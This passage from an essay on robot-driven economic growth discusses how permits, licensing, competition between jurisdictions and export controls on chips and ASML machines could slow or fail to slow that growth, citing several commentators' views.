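Governments could slow growth without banning robots. Clancy points out that builders usually need planning permission and environmental assessments, that many professions require licences, and that democracies change such rules slowly. A factory that robots could build in six months might wait two years for a permit. That wait would lengthen every cycle of growth if it came after investors had committed their money, but it would matter much less if they applied for the next ten permits in advance.

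Cunningham thinks the incentive to evade or repeal such rules would grow as the gap between actual and possible output widened. Besiroglu made a similar point in the debate but was less certain, because regulation has held back nuclear power and other valuable technologies for decades.

Binder accepts that regulation would slow deployment but doubts that restraint could last. If one American state kept robots out, factories would move to another. If the United States refused the technology and China didn't, China would soon have a much larger industrial base. Even an agreement between the two would work only if it also stopped every other country. The arithmetic supports him if growth is as fast as he thinks. A country that started with 1% of the world's industry and doubled it every year would have more than the rest of the world combined in less than seven years, if the rest didn't grow.

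To grow that fast, though, such a country would need to be able to make or buy everything its robots require. Governments that agreed to restrict exports of advanced chips and ASML's machines could slow a robot industry elsewhere without controlling every factory in it. They would lose much of that power if another country learned to make the machines, or if older chips proved good enough for robots.
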